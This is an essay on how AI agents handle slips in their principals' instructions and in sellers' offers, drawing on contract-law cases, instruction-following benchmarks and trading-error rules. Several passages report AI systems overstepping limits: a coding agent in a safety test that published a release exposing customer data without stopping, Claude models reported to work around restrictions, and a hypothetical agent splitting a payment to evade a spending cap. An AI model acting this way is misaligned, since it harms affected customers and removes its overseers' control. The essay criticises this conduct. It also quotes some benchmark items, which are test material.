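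The agent does not always have to decide whether an instruction is a slip or an unwise choice. Suppose a manager asks it to draft terms with a late-payment charge of 10% a month, compounded. At that rate a debt of £1,000 grows to £3,138 in a year. She may have meant 10% a year, chosen 10% a month without working out the total, or wanted to frighten late payers. The agent can draft the clause as ordered, add a note above it giving the £3,138 figure, and ask whether she wants that rate. She might reply "I meant a year", which would show a slip, or "I had no idea, make it 2%", which would show a change of mind, but either way she supplies the new figure.

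## Texts that claim to be final and orders to follow the letter

People sometimes try to rule out corrections in advance. The parties to a contract may declare that the document is their whole agreement, and a manager may tell her agent to do exactly what she writes and correct nothing. But people also make slips in texts they want others to treat as final.

### Why earlier talks usually don't count

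In American courts, the parol evidence rule stops anyone from using an earlier agreement to contradict a written contract that the parties meant to be final. If they also meant it to be complete, nobody may use an earlier agreement to add terms within its scope. "Parol" means spoken, but the rule covers earlier letters and drafts too, as Open Casebook's *Interpretation* explains. It does not cover what the parties say afterwards, because they can always change their contract.

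Open Casebook's *Parol evidence rule* reproduces an example from the Restatement. The owner of a city lot agrees orally with a buyer to pay up to $45 for a new sidewalk. The buyer's lawyer draws up a contract that makes the owner pay the whole cost, and the owner signs it without reading it. If that contract is final, the $45 limit no longer applies.

The rule is hard on the owner, but it protects people who rely on documents. Open Casebook's *The Parol Evidence Rule* describes a Minnesota case in which people guaranteed "any and all sums of money" requested by a milling company they had an interest in. When they were sued, they said they had orally agreed on a limit. The court held them to the document because contracts would otherwise depend on a litigant's story of the negotiations. It allowed an exception for fraud and mistake.

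Lawyers often invoke the rule with a merger clause (in England, an "entire agreement clause"), which declares that the document is the whole agreement. *The Interpretation of Commercial Contracts* (2017) found merger clauses in 75.28% of 1,521 contracts that companies disclosed to the U.S. securities regulator. A merger clause, especially a conspicuous one, helps show that a document is complete, but the Restatement's comments say that "a writing cannot of itself prove its own completeness".

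### Why a court can still correct the document

Section 214 of the Restatement lets courts consider the same earlier talks when someone seeks to prove a mistake or obtain reformation. The owner of the lot cannot argue that the $45 limit still applies alongside the contract, but he can argue that he and the buyer both thought the contract contained it, and ask a judge to write it in. He would need clear and convincing evidence, and he would probably fail if the buyer had openly asked him to pay the whole cost.

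A Pennsylvania employee won on this ground in the appeal court decision *Voracek v. Crown Castle USA Inc* (Del Sole, 2006). In 1999 Steven Voracek hesitated to join Crown because its contract included a one-year non-compete provision. The vice president recruiting him showed him the company's executive agreement, which offset that provision with a year's severance pay. The human resources department then prepared a package with the standard agreement, which had no severance term, and Voracek signed it. When Crown laid him off in 2001, it refused to pay severance, citing a clause under which the signed agreement replaced all earlier ones.

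The court upheld reformation and an award of $98,194, plus $13,045 for Voracek's lawyers. The vice president had testified that he knew of only one such agreement and believed it was in the package. Because the vice president had been acting for Crown, his account was harder to dismiss than Voracek's. Neither man had meant to use the standard agreement, so they had not meant to adopt its merger clause.

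English judges reason in much the same way. In *Milton Keynes v Viridor (Community Recycling MK) Limited* (Coulson, 2017), a recycling company offered a council £500,000 a year, "indexed for inflation", and the council accepted. A consultant then sent the council's solicitor an earlier version of the payment schedule, which went into the final contract. The signed contract said "[to be inserted in final tender]" where the figure should have been.

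The company argued that the entire agreement clause counted against rectification. Coulson held that the "entire agreement" was the contract as rectified, since the uncorrected version did not record what the parties had agreed. He took this reasoning from a 2016 case about a financial swap. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* describes how an administrative mistake in that case had put the wrong document in front of the parties. In Milton Keynes, enforcing the clause literally would have left the contract without a price.

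Combe's *The whole deal* (2010) quotes a Scottish judge's remark that a defectively expressed document cannot "haul itself up by its own bootstraps". If the parties signed the wrong document, a sentence in it declaring it final is part of the mistake.

### Parties who want nobody to reopen the text

Some businesses may nevertheless want a text that no one can reopen. Schwartz and Scott (2010), in *Contract Interpretation Redux*, argue that sophisticated parties prefer courts to stick to the written words. These parties pay for precise drafting so that each side can rely on its rights, invest in the deal and avoid expensive litigation. Combe quotes a similar complaint from 1997: "Either there is finality or there is not".

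This objection has some force, because even a strong claim of mistake can be expensive to resolve. Coulson called the council's case overwhelming, but it still needed a three-day hearing, more than seven years after the parties signed. Yet businesses that pay for precise drafting presumably want a court to enforce the terms they negotiated, and holding them to a form that a consultant attached by accident defeats that purpose. They might still accept the occasional wrong document to avoid ever having to litigate a mistake, but a standard merger clause is poor evidence that they chose to.

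Judges can give more weight to a clause that the parties discussed. The In-House Lawyer's *Rectification possible despite entire agreement clause* describes a 2010 dispute involving a distributor of spinal implants. After two months of confused drafting, the parties signed less than an hour before launching the product, and the contract left out compensation they had agreed on. The judge found no evidence that they had considered the entire agreement clause, and he rectified the contract. He suggested that their earlier talks might have counted for less if they had negotiated the clause.

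Combe contrasts this with a contract for a sewage works that contained 43 conditions over 130 pages. One side's lawyer argued that such careful drafting, together with an entire agreement clause, made rectification harder to obtain. The judge left the point open, but the argument makes sense if it is about how likely a mistake is, because careful people who choose to make a text final probably checked it, though they may still have missed something.

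### An order that replaces earlier ones

A manager can give her agent something close to a merger clause. Suppose she approves a plan on Monday to delete the old backups, then writes on Thursday, "This replaces everything I told you before. Delete all backups newer than 30 days." Monday's plan is no longer an instruction, so the agent may not carry it out in place of the new order. But the plan is still evidence that "newer" may be a slip, just as a judge may read superseded letters to find a mistake in a contract, so the agent should ask her what she meant.

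How strong her declaration is as evidence depends on how she came to write it. If it comes from a template she uses for every order, it appears above both slips and deliberate orders, so it isn't evidence of whether this order is a slip. "I do mean newer" is much better evidence. If one in five orders this odd is a slip, as before, and someone who had slipped would be 50 times less likely to add those words than someone who meant it, the chance of a slip falls to about 0.5%. With $500,000 at stake, the expected loss is still about $2,500, so it is worth spending $20 to ask her. But if she writes "newer, including last night's", there is no need to ask because she has already answered the question.

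### Orders to correct nothing

An order to correct nothing often has a good reason. A teacher preparing a proofreading test may ask an agent to lay out a page and keep every misspelling. The agent should keep them all, even if the heading reads "Proofreeding test" and could be a joke or a slip. When it has finished, it can mention the heading to her so she can fix it before printing if it was a slip.

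Models have often had difficulty following such orders. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions that go against habits they learn in training. It is named after IFEval, an older test in which a program checks whether a model has followed instructions. The new test has 1,012 questions in eight categories, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for three sentences containing one, two and three typing errors respectively. Others ask for code without comments, or for correct answers to exactly five out of ten easy questions.

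Experts wrote the first questions, models generated more, and experts reviewed the results. Other models graded the answers, agreeing with human experts 98% of the time after the researchers had refined the grading. The table gives some of the English scores, in percent:

| Model | Making deliberate errors | Pointing out a faulty question | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 88.4 | 56.7 | 75.7 |
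| GPT-5 (high) | 83.7 | 60.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 83.7 | 29.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.2 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 56.6 | 5.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B (without thinking) | 14.0 | 27.0 | 30.4 |

The middle column is the most relevant to slips. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model has to choose their total output over 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The correct total is 1,520, so a good answer points out that none of the options is right. Claude 4 Opus was good at producing errors on request but usually failed to point out errors in the question. An agent ordered to correct nothing needs both abilities, because it has to leave a suspected slip unchanged and report it.

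Each of these two categories has only about 45 English questions, so small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues compare their questions to an IQ test and do not claim that people need such answers in practice. Still, the larger Qwen3 model without thinking ranked fifth on IFEval, which tests ordinary instructions, and only fifteenth on the new test. A model can therefore follow ordinary instructions well and still revert to its usual behavior when given an unusual one.

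Later overall scores are only slightly higher. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* reports a top score of 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, followed by 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 78.9 for ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro. ByteDance researchers helped build the test. GPT-5.2 scored 72.3, slightly below GPT-5's average across the two languages. ByteDance did not break these scores down by category, so it is unclear whether newer models have become better at pointing out faulty questions.

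The problem also appears in longer coding work. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models on 256 rules, and every model did worse on rules that went against its defaults. Since models have different defaults, *ReFormBench* (2026) first records how each model formats an answer without formatting instructions, then asks it for a different format.

### When a program checks the result

A developer may have a technical reason for an odd rule. Suppose she tells an agent to end each report with "COMPLEAT". It looks like a typing error, but a program the agent cannot see may search for exactly that spelling. If the agent corrected it, the program would treat every report as unfinished. Following the rule does little harm even if the spelling is a slip, so the agent should follow it and mention the spelling once.

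The developer can also make an error in the instruction or the program, so that the two disagree. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports such errors in IFEval. One prompt asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but the grading program was set to require fewer than six, so a model that followed the prompt would fail. The researchers changed the prompt to match the program, which made the test consistent but did not establish what its author had meant. An agent that finds such a conflict in real work should report it, since either the instruction or the program may be wrong.

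### When the order itself contains a slip

Another IFEval prompt included instructions to repeat a sentence word for word, including its commas, and to avoid commas. No answer can follow both instructions to the letter. The author may have wanted no commas in the rest of the answer, but answering on that basis requires interpreting the prompt.

The backup order is more dangerous because the agent can carry it out. Suppose the manager writes "Follow this to the letter and correct nothing: delete all backups newer than 30 days". If "newer" is a slip, she wanted strict obedience to an order she only thought she had written. Deleting the recent backups is therefore no safer because of her demand, but she has still forbidden the agent to delete the old ones instead, even if it reports the change. She may have added the demand because an earlier agent had silently overridden her. The agent can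 ask which backups she means without disobeying her, because asking changes none of her words.

The demand for literal compliance can itself be the mistake. A user who writes "Edit the attached report. Correct nothing" may have left out "but the spelling" at the end. The agent should ask here too, because it cannot edit a report without changing it.

Some principals also tell an agent not to ask questions. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, describes a run in which the model Kimi-K3 had instructions to work autonomously, with its approval policy set to "never". Its task included letting anyone download internal support files, which would expose customers' data. The model recognised the danger and considered pausing, but decided that asking "isn't really an option". It made the change, published the release, and recommended a security review only in its final report. In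 another run with the same settings, the model read the instruction as "about completing tasks autonomously, not about bypassing safety judgment" and stopped.

The order in that test was risky rather than mistyped, but the second reading also applies to suspected slips. Someone who tells an agent to work without approvals usually wants to avoid routine interruptions, and isn't confirming every word of the orders she gives later. If one step looks like a slip and could do serious harm, the agent can complete the other steps and leave that one until she has seen its report.

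### Limits that block the task

Restrictions need separate treatment because they are meant to stop an agent in some cases. Being blocked is therefore hardly evidence that whoever set the restriction did not mean to block the task. If an agent could treat every inconvenient restriction as a mistake, restrictions would apply only when it did not want to break them.

Suppose a developer caps each payment by a travel agent's AI at $400, and a user wants a hotel room that costs $450. The AI could make two payments of $225, each within the wording of the cap, but the developer would lose the control she wanted over larger bookings. The AI should tell the user that it can't pay for this room and offer a cheaper one. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had worked around restrictions instead of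 stopping.

A spending limit can still contain a mistake. A $4 cap would block every hotel booking the developer built the product to make, which is much stronger evidence of a mistake than one blocked booking. But the AI cannot tell whether she meant $40, $400 or $4,000, so it should report the problem to her and pay nothing in the meantime. It can reserve the room if the hotel takes bookings without payment.

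## Taking advantage of another party's slip

An agent will also encounter slips made by the other side of a deal. If a supplier means to charge $40 for a box of paper but lists it at $0.40, the office's agent could save its manager money by ordering at the listed price. Accepting an offer while knowing that its terms are a mistake is called snapping up, and a person who does it generally cannot hold the other side to the offer.

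The leading English case is *Hartog v Colin and Shields*, from 1939. The sellers offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant that price per piece. A piece was worth about a third as much as a pound, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. The two sides had always discussed prices per piece, as was usual in the trade. The judge held that the buyer must have known the offer was a mistake, and that his acceptance did not create a binding contract.

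Courts normally hold people to what they appear to have agreed to, because others rely on appearances. A buyer who knows that the words are wrong is not relying on them. This reasoning covers only mistakes about the terms. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) illustrates this limit with two English cases. In an 1871 case, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. The sale stood if the farmer knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old, but not if he knew the trainer thought the contract promised old oats. In a 2008 case, a company settled a claim over delays in unloading a ship, but its employee had the wrong date for when the unloading ended. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing, and the settlement was still binding.

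English law therefore lets a party profit from the other side's ignorance of the facts, but not from terms it knows the other side did not mean. This distinction resembles the one between an unwise choice and a slip.

### Printers for $66

In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled on a pricing error on a shopping website. In January 2003, someone working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from 3,854 Singapore dollars to 66. Before the retailer noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six of them, who knew one another, ordered 1,606, which would have cost them about $106,000 instead of almost $6.2 million. The retailer's system had confirmed the orders automatically, so contracts appeared to exist.

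The buyers' own messages damaged their case. A friend told the first buyer he thought it was "one of the wrong posted price". When the friend asked how many he wanted, the buyer replied "as many as I can!" The buyer then emailed 54 people to say he did not know whether the price was an error, adding "No harm trying right?"

Several of the others had looked up what the printer normally cost. One said he had been thinking only about his profit, but he could not have worked it out without seeing how far the price was from normal. Another, a lawyer, said he had supposed the model was obsolete, and the trial judge asked him what he would have done with 100 obsolete commercial printers.

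The sixth buyer knew the least. His brother woke him at about 3 a.m., and the buyer told him to order some printers without saying how many. The brother ordered 330. The court thought it reasonable to treat the buyer as knowing whatever his brother knew. That precedent could count against anyone who hopes to profit from an agent's discoveries without being told about them.

The error came to light at about 9.15 that morning, when a prospective customer asked an employee whether the price was right.

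### Knowing and having reason to know

The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract is void only if the buyer actually knew of the mistake, rejecting the trial judge's view that it was enough that the buyers ought to have known. But a judge can infer knowledge from what a reasonable person would have realised, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. A buyer with a "real reason" to suspect a mistake must therefore ask whether there is one. If he merely ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, provided he behaved unconscionably.

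The difference matters to anyone who has honestly bought the goods from the original buyer. If the contract is void, the original buyer has no rights to pass on, but if a court has to set the contract aside, the court can protect the later buyer first.

American law depends less on what the other party was thinking. Under section 153 of the Restatement, a party can escape a contract if he was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake made the exchange seriously worse for him, and he did not bear the risk of it. He must also show that the other party had reason to know of the mistake, that the other party's fault caused it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

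In one of the Restatement's examples, a builder bids $150,000 after accidentally leaving a $50,000 item out of his total. If the customer has no reason to suspect the mistake, the builder needs to show that enforcement would be unconscionable. If every rival bid was close to $200,000, his case is much easier because the customer had reason to know of the mistake. He would have more difficulty under the English rule, since he meant to write $150,000 and was wrong only in his calculation.

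### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

People can also benefit from a slip without accepting an offer. In August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to tick three boxes in the payment software, and they ticked one. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million.

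A person who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. New York law makes an exception for a creditor who receives what he is owed without notice of the mistake. In February 2021 the trial judge applied this exception to Revlon's lenders, whom Citibank had paid by mistake. The payments matched the debt to the cent, and the lenders had believed that Revlon was repaying early. It had seemed almost irrational to suppose that a bank like Citibank would make such an error.

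The federal appeal court in New York reversed the trial judge in September 2022 for two reasons. First, the loan was not due until 2023, so the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment. Second, a prudent investor would have asked about the payment, and a call to Citibank would have settled the matter. Revlon was in serious financial trouble, its debt was trading far below face value, and nobody had sent the notice that should have come before an early repayment.

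The lenders' honest belief did not protect them, because the information they already had contained warning signs. An AI agent that handles payments can compare a receipt with the loan agreement and the borrower's finances in seconds, so its principal will find it hard to argue that checking was too much trouble.

### A price 250 times too high

In *Quoine*, no person on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore for cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. B2C2 traded there using a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The fault developed over six days in April 2017:

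1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own quoting program, which accounted for about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange. The program could no longer read prices elsewhere and stopped placing orders between bitcoin and ether.
2. The remaining orders gradually ran out. With so few prices to go by, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
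3. B2C2's program normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it had too few orders to read, it used a fallback price that Boonen had chosen, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
4. The customers' automatic purchases reached B2C2's offers. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12.4 bitcoin, for 3,092.5 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Under its terms, completed orders were irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because of mistake.

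Four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected that defence. They reasoned that the customers had made no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as their makers intended. The customers had only assumed, wrongly, that the exchange would function properly.

The majority also held that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges considered what Boonen knew, as the person who had decided what the output would be. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set it to profit from such a mistake. They would also have counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

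The evidence favoured Boonen. He had included a fallback price to keep the program running in an empty market and to protect B2C2 if someone unexpectedly accepted that price. He had lowered it twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen.

Quoine had proposed a different test, which was to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to be bound by the trades their programs made and had not bargained for a chance to review the terms first.

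Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the majority's test was artificial. Because Boonen could not have foreseen these particular trades, Quoine could succeed only by showing that every possible trade at his price would have to be a mistake. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Boonen himself had answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, in an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown".

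He would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since B2C2 recognised the error at once and reversing them would have harmed nobody. Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind, because a mouse chewing through a cable could have had the same effect. He also thought it unconscionable to keep a benefit after discovering it came from a mistake. He recalled a case of his own in which a man bought a car and insisted on keeping the valuable number plate that the seller had left on it by accident. The court made the buyer pay for the plate.

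Mance has the stronger argument about knowledge. Under the majority's test, a programmer who never thinks about who might accept an absurd price is safer than one who does. The majority has a stronger case on certainty, because traders act on completed trades immediately. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade if undoing it would hurt an honest third party, and nobody had argued that these sales were a reason to refuse.

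Exchanges can avoid the question by adopting rules for cancelling trades at absurd prices. Quoine had posted such a rule on its website but had not given users enough notice to make it part of their contracts.

### When the agent can recognise the error

The majority's test depends on finding a person who decided in advance how the program would behave. In a comment on the trial ruling, the law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) pointed out that the case would have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits. Language models make that problem common. An agent might find a $66 printer at 2 a.m., while its principal is asleep and long after its developer trained it, so neither knows about the offer. But the agent's log may show that it considered the price almost certainly an error and was ordering 500 before the seller noticed.

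If a court looked only at what the developer and the principal knew, the principal could keep the kind of bargain that the six buyers in Singapore lost. A court could avoid this by treating the agent's findings as the principal's knowledge, just as the sleepy buyer was treated as knowing what his brother knew. That would extend a rule about human agents to software, and some judges may hesitate to say that software knows anything.

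Mance's test doesn't require them to. A court would ask what a reasonable buyer would have thought given the information in front of the agent, and the log would show what that information was. This makes his test much less hypothetical for a modern agent than it was for B2C2's program. The test also gives principals less reason to prefer an agent that avoids noticing errors. Otherwise a manager might choose one that never compares prices, since its log would never show that it had noticed an error. If she did so on purpose, a judge could call it wilful blindness, but that would be hard to prove if the agent came that way by default.

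Some agents in 2025 did fail to compare offers or check costs. In Magentic Marketplace, a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, models strongly favoured the first offer they received, even when better ones followed. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model running a small office shop quoted prices without checking its costs and sold some goods at a loss. Its customers had no particular reason to suspect a mistake, because shops often sell things cheaply on purpose.

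Neither experiment tested snapping up. A suitable test would give an agent two equally low prices, one with a clearance notice and one with an obviously misplaced decimal point. It would record whether the agent queries the second price and whether it orders more than its principal needs, which is the clearest sign that it is exploiting the error.

### Rules for automated contracts

Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Ohio's version, as published on the legal database Trellis, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. Section 10 of the uniform act helps an individual who makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Suppose a manager orders 100 boxes of paper instead of 10 by mistyping on a supplier's website, which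 charges her without showing a confirmation page. She can avoid the order if she promptly reports the error, follows reasonable instructions for returning the paper and has not benefited from the paper.

The section encourages sellers to add a confirmation step, but it covers only errors made by an "individual", which means a human being. If the manager's AI agent makes the error, or if two agents are dealing with each other, the act generally leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

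The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), covers some of that ground in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which countries can adopt as their own legislation. What an automated system does generally counts as the act of the person using it, even if the result was unexpected. An optional provision, Article 8, prevents the other party from relying on the action if two conditions hold:

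- the person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that he did not expect it.

If the office's agent malfunctions and orders 1,000 boxes, a supplier that has sold the office 10 a month for years could not insist on the sale. The result in *Quoine* is less clear. The two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but the second condition depends on what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation would have known. Quoine has a good argument if that situation includes the data reaching B2C2's program, but B2C2 has one if only its staff's knowledge counts, because they had not yet seen the trades. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a person's state of mind when a machine acts for them, but left the question to judges.

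The European Law Institute, which proposes legal reforms, has drafted rules for software that shops on behalf of consumers. According to its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, suppliers must let consumers confirm the software's decisions, object to them, or opt out entirely. The rules also limit when the software's actions count as the consumer's own.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes clauses that businesses can put in their contracts. The working draft, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action that falls outside the limits in the contract, one that the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the user's own settings.

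The choice of definition can decide who pays. Suppose the contract allows orders of up to 500 boxes, the office's settings limit its agent to 20, and the agent orders 100. Under the definition based on settings, the office could escape the order even though the supplier may never have seen the limit of 20. Unlike Article 8, none of the three definitions requires the supplier to have had any reason to know.

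One version of the clause on who is bound also lets the office choose to keep an unexpected order. If paper prices are rising, the office could keep the agent's mistakes that turned out well and reject the rest. The duty to give prompt notice limits this, though perhaps not much when prices change by the second. Another version binds the office unless it promptly objects, which makes the supplier's position clearer.

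### Loyalty to the principal and fairness to the seller

Training a model to please its principal will encourage it to correct her slips, because doing so protects her from loss, but discourage it from pointing out a seller's slips, because doing so may cost her a windfall. Developers should therefore not assume that a model that catches its principal's typing errors will be equally quick to mention a seller's.

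The agent should also put this question to the supplier rather than the manager. Only the manager can say how many boxes she meant to order, but she can't say what price the supplier meant to charge, so the agent should ask the supplier whether $0.40 is correct. If it instead decides that $0.40 must mean $40 and pays that, it is spending the manager's money on a guess.

One could object that the agent works for the manager, and that a loyal agent should take any lawful bargain. This is right for many bargains. If a dealer offers a desk for $200 without realising that collectors would pay $5,000, the agent may buy it and say nothing, as long as it does not mislead the dealer. The dealer meant to ask $200, and negotiation would be impossible if each side had to correct the other's judgment. The agent also does not have to question every discount, since paper priced at $28 instead of $40 is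 probably on sale.

The objection fails when the price is plainly a slip, because the manager gets very little from a contract that the seller can escape. If the agent asks about the price and it is genuine, the agent can still buy, unless the stock runs out in the meantime. If the price is a mistake, the manager loses only a gain that the law would probably not have let her keep.

Some sellers never notice a small error, and others honour it to avoid bad publicity, so a scrupulous agent will sometimes cost its principal money. This loss matters less than it seems to, because sellers can afford to be generous only while few people find their mistakes. The wrong printer price was online for more than four days before the first of the six buyers heard about it from a friend. Agents that searched constantly for such errors could buy a seller's entire stock within minutes. The manager would also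 be exposed to these agents as soon as she mistyped a price of her own.

The agent's question must give the seller a real chance to notice the mistake. Mance discusses a 1989 Canadian case in which a company received a bill of sale for a building that the owner had already agreed to sell to someone else. The company checked that the employee it was dealing with had authority to sell, but it carefully avoided asking about the sale itself, and the court set the transaction aside. An agent does much the same thing if it asks whether the $0.40 paper is in stock but not whether the price is right.

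If the manager replies "Order 1,000 before they notice", the agent should decline and tell her that the supplier could probably cancel the order. If she needs her usual 10 boxes that day, the agent can order them and ask about the price in the same message, so the supplier can correct the error before shipping.

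## Erroneous trades and order limits in financial markets

The Singapore courts took almost three years to decide who could keep the profit from the abnormal trades in *Quoine*. An American stock exchange usually settles a disputed trade within about an hour, because the official mostly compares two prices rather than investigating what the parties intended.

### Cancelling a trade by percentage

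Nasdaq (2022) calls a trade "clearly erroneous" when there is an obvious error in any of its terms, such as the price, the number of shares or the choice of security. That sounds like a judge's test for a slip, but the official applies an arithmetical one. He starts from the reference price, which is normally the last price at which the share sold on any exchange before the disputed trade. He can generally cancel the trade only if its price differs from the reference price by at least a set percentage:

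| Reference price | Regular hours (9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m.) | Early and late trading |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

If an event affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold is 30%, because cancelling so many trades could itself disrupt the market.

The firm that made the error normally has 30 minutes from the trade to complain. An exchange official, who is not a party to the trade, usually decides within another 30 minutes. A firm that loses more than two complaints in a month pays $250 for each one after the second.

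Suppose a share last sold for $40. At 8.10 a.m. a trader means to bid up to $40.60 for 1,000 shares but types $46.00. Few people are selling at that hour, and he pays $46, which is 15% above the last price. The threshold for a $40 share in early trading is 10%, or $44. If the trader complains by 8.40, the official can cancel the trade, but may also consider other factors, such as whether the company has just released news. If the trader had typed $43, he would have paid 7.5% above the last price and the trade would stand.

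The exchange cancels the trade and leaves the trader to place a new order, so the official does not have to work out that the trader meant $40.60. A judge who corrects a contract, however, must know what the right words were, and the buyer in *Project Angel* lost partly because there was more than one possible correction.

Many trades take place away from the exchanges. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, covers these in a parallel rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, with the same percentages. FINRA generally cancels a trade if an exchange has cancelled similar ones. If the exchanges disagree, it does not cancel the trade.

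### Stopping the trade in advance

The percentages for regular hours now apply to few trades. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the exchanges reduced their officials' discretion over cancellations. They later introduced Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price bands, which prevent most trades far from the current price.

The bands follow the average price over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), they usually extend 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for most others, if the share closed above $3 the day before. They are wider for cheaper shares and for some shares near the end of the day. If the trader had made his error at 11 a.m. in a large company's shares, with an average price of $40, the bands would have run from $38 to $42. He could have paid at most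 $42 per share, $1.40 more than he intended, and he would normally have had no right to a review.

A real change in a company's value can also push its price against a band. When bids reach the upper band or offers reach the lower one, traders have 15 seconds to complete or withdraw those orders. If they do not, trading in the share stops for five minutes. In 2025 bids or offers reached a band in this way 97,195 times, and trading stopped 10,763 times.

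In October 2022 the exchanges largely stopped reviewing trades made within the price bands. NYSE Arca explained in the Federal Register (2022) that it was better to prevent a bad trade than to cancel it, and that traders wanted certainty that a trade inside the bands would stand. Officials can still review trades in securities that have no bands, mainly rights and warrants, and trades that got past the bands because of a technical fault.

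Exchange officials can also step in when the reference price is wrong. In one of NYSE Arca's examples, a share that closed at $20 on another market opens on its new exchange at $0.20 because someone entered an order incorrectly. The price bands then form around $0.20, so trades near that price look normal. The official can use $20 as the reference price instead and cancel the trades. An agent that compares each order with the previous one can make the same error. If last month's order for 100 boxes of paper was a mistake, another order for 100 this month will look routine.

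American exchanges planned to begin trading through the night on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Few people trade at night, so a single mistaken order can move prices a long way. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, approved temporary price bands in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and stay fixed all night. Exchanges set the limits 20% above the higher, and 20% below the lower, of a share's official closing price and its last price as of 7.45 p.m. For shares that closed at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 away.

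The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) records that Nasdaq will also use its clearly erroneous rules at night. This could bring back the uncertainty that the exchanges removed from daytime trading. Suppose both reference prices are $100, and someone buys at $110. The trade is inside the band, which ends at $120. But if Nasdaq applies the 6% threshold it set for early and late trading, the buyer could still ask an official to cancel the trade.

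### Limits inside the firm

Because an exchange receives an order only after a broker has sent it, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Each firm sets its own limits. Some checks are hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader cannot override. Others are soft blocks, which warn the trader or hold the order until someone releases it.

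FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance, describes how such limits fail. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business, exempt certain types of order, or raise a limit temporarily without a way to ensure it is lowered again. FINRA recommends that staff who release an order after a soft block write down why, and that a supervisor review their reasons separately. It also advises firms to have a backup in case a data source is missing.

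Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* describes a firm that set its limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective". According to the SEC, the firm's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

### One yen a share

On 8 December 2005 an employee of Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share in J-Com, a staffing company making its stock market debut, for 610,000 yen. The employee instead offered 610,000 shares, about 40 times as many as existed, at 1 yen each. The software displayed a warning, but the employee went ahead.

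The Tokyo Stock Exchange had daily price limits, so nobody could buy the shares for 1 yen. Those limits did not cap the number of shares in an order. Mizuho noticed the error and tried to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's system blocked the cancellation. The firm lost about 40 billion yen.

A price limit could catch the wrong price in this slip but not the wrong number of shares. The American percentages also apply only to price. Nasdaq's definition of an error includes the wrong number of shares, but an official who compares prices will find nothing wrong with an order for ten times too many shares if it traded close to the market price.

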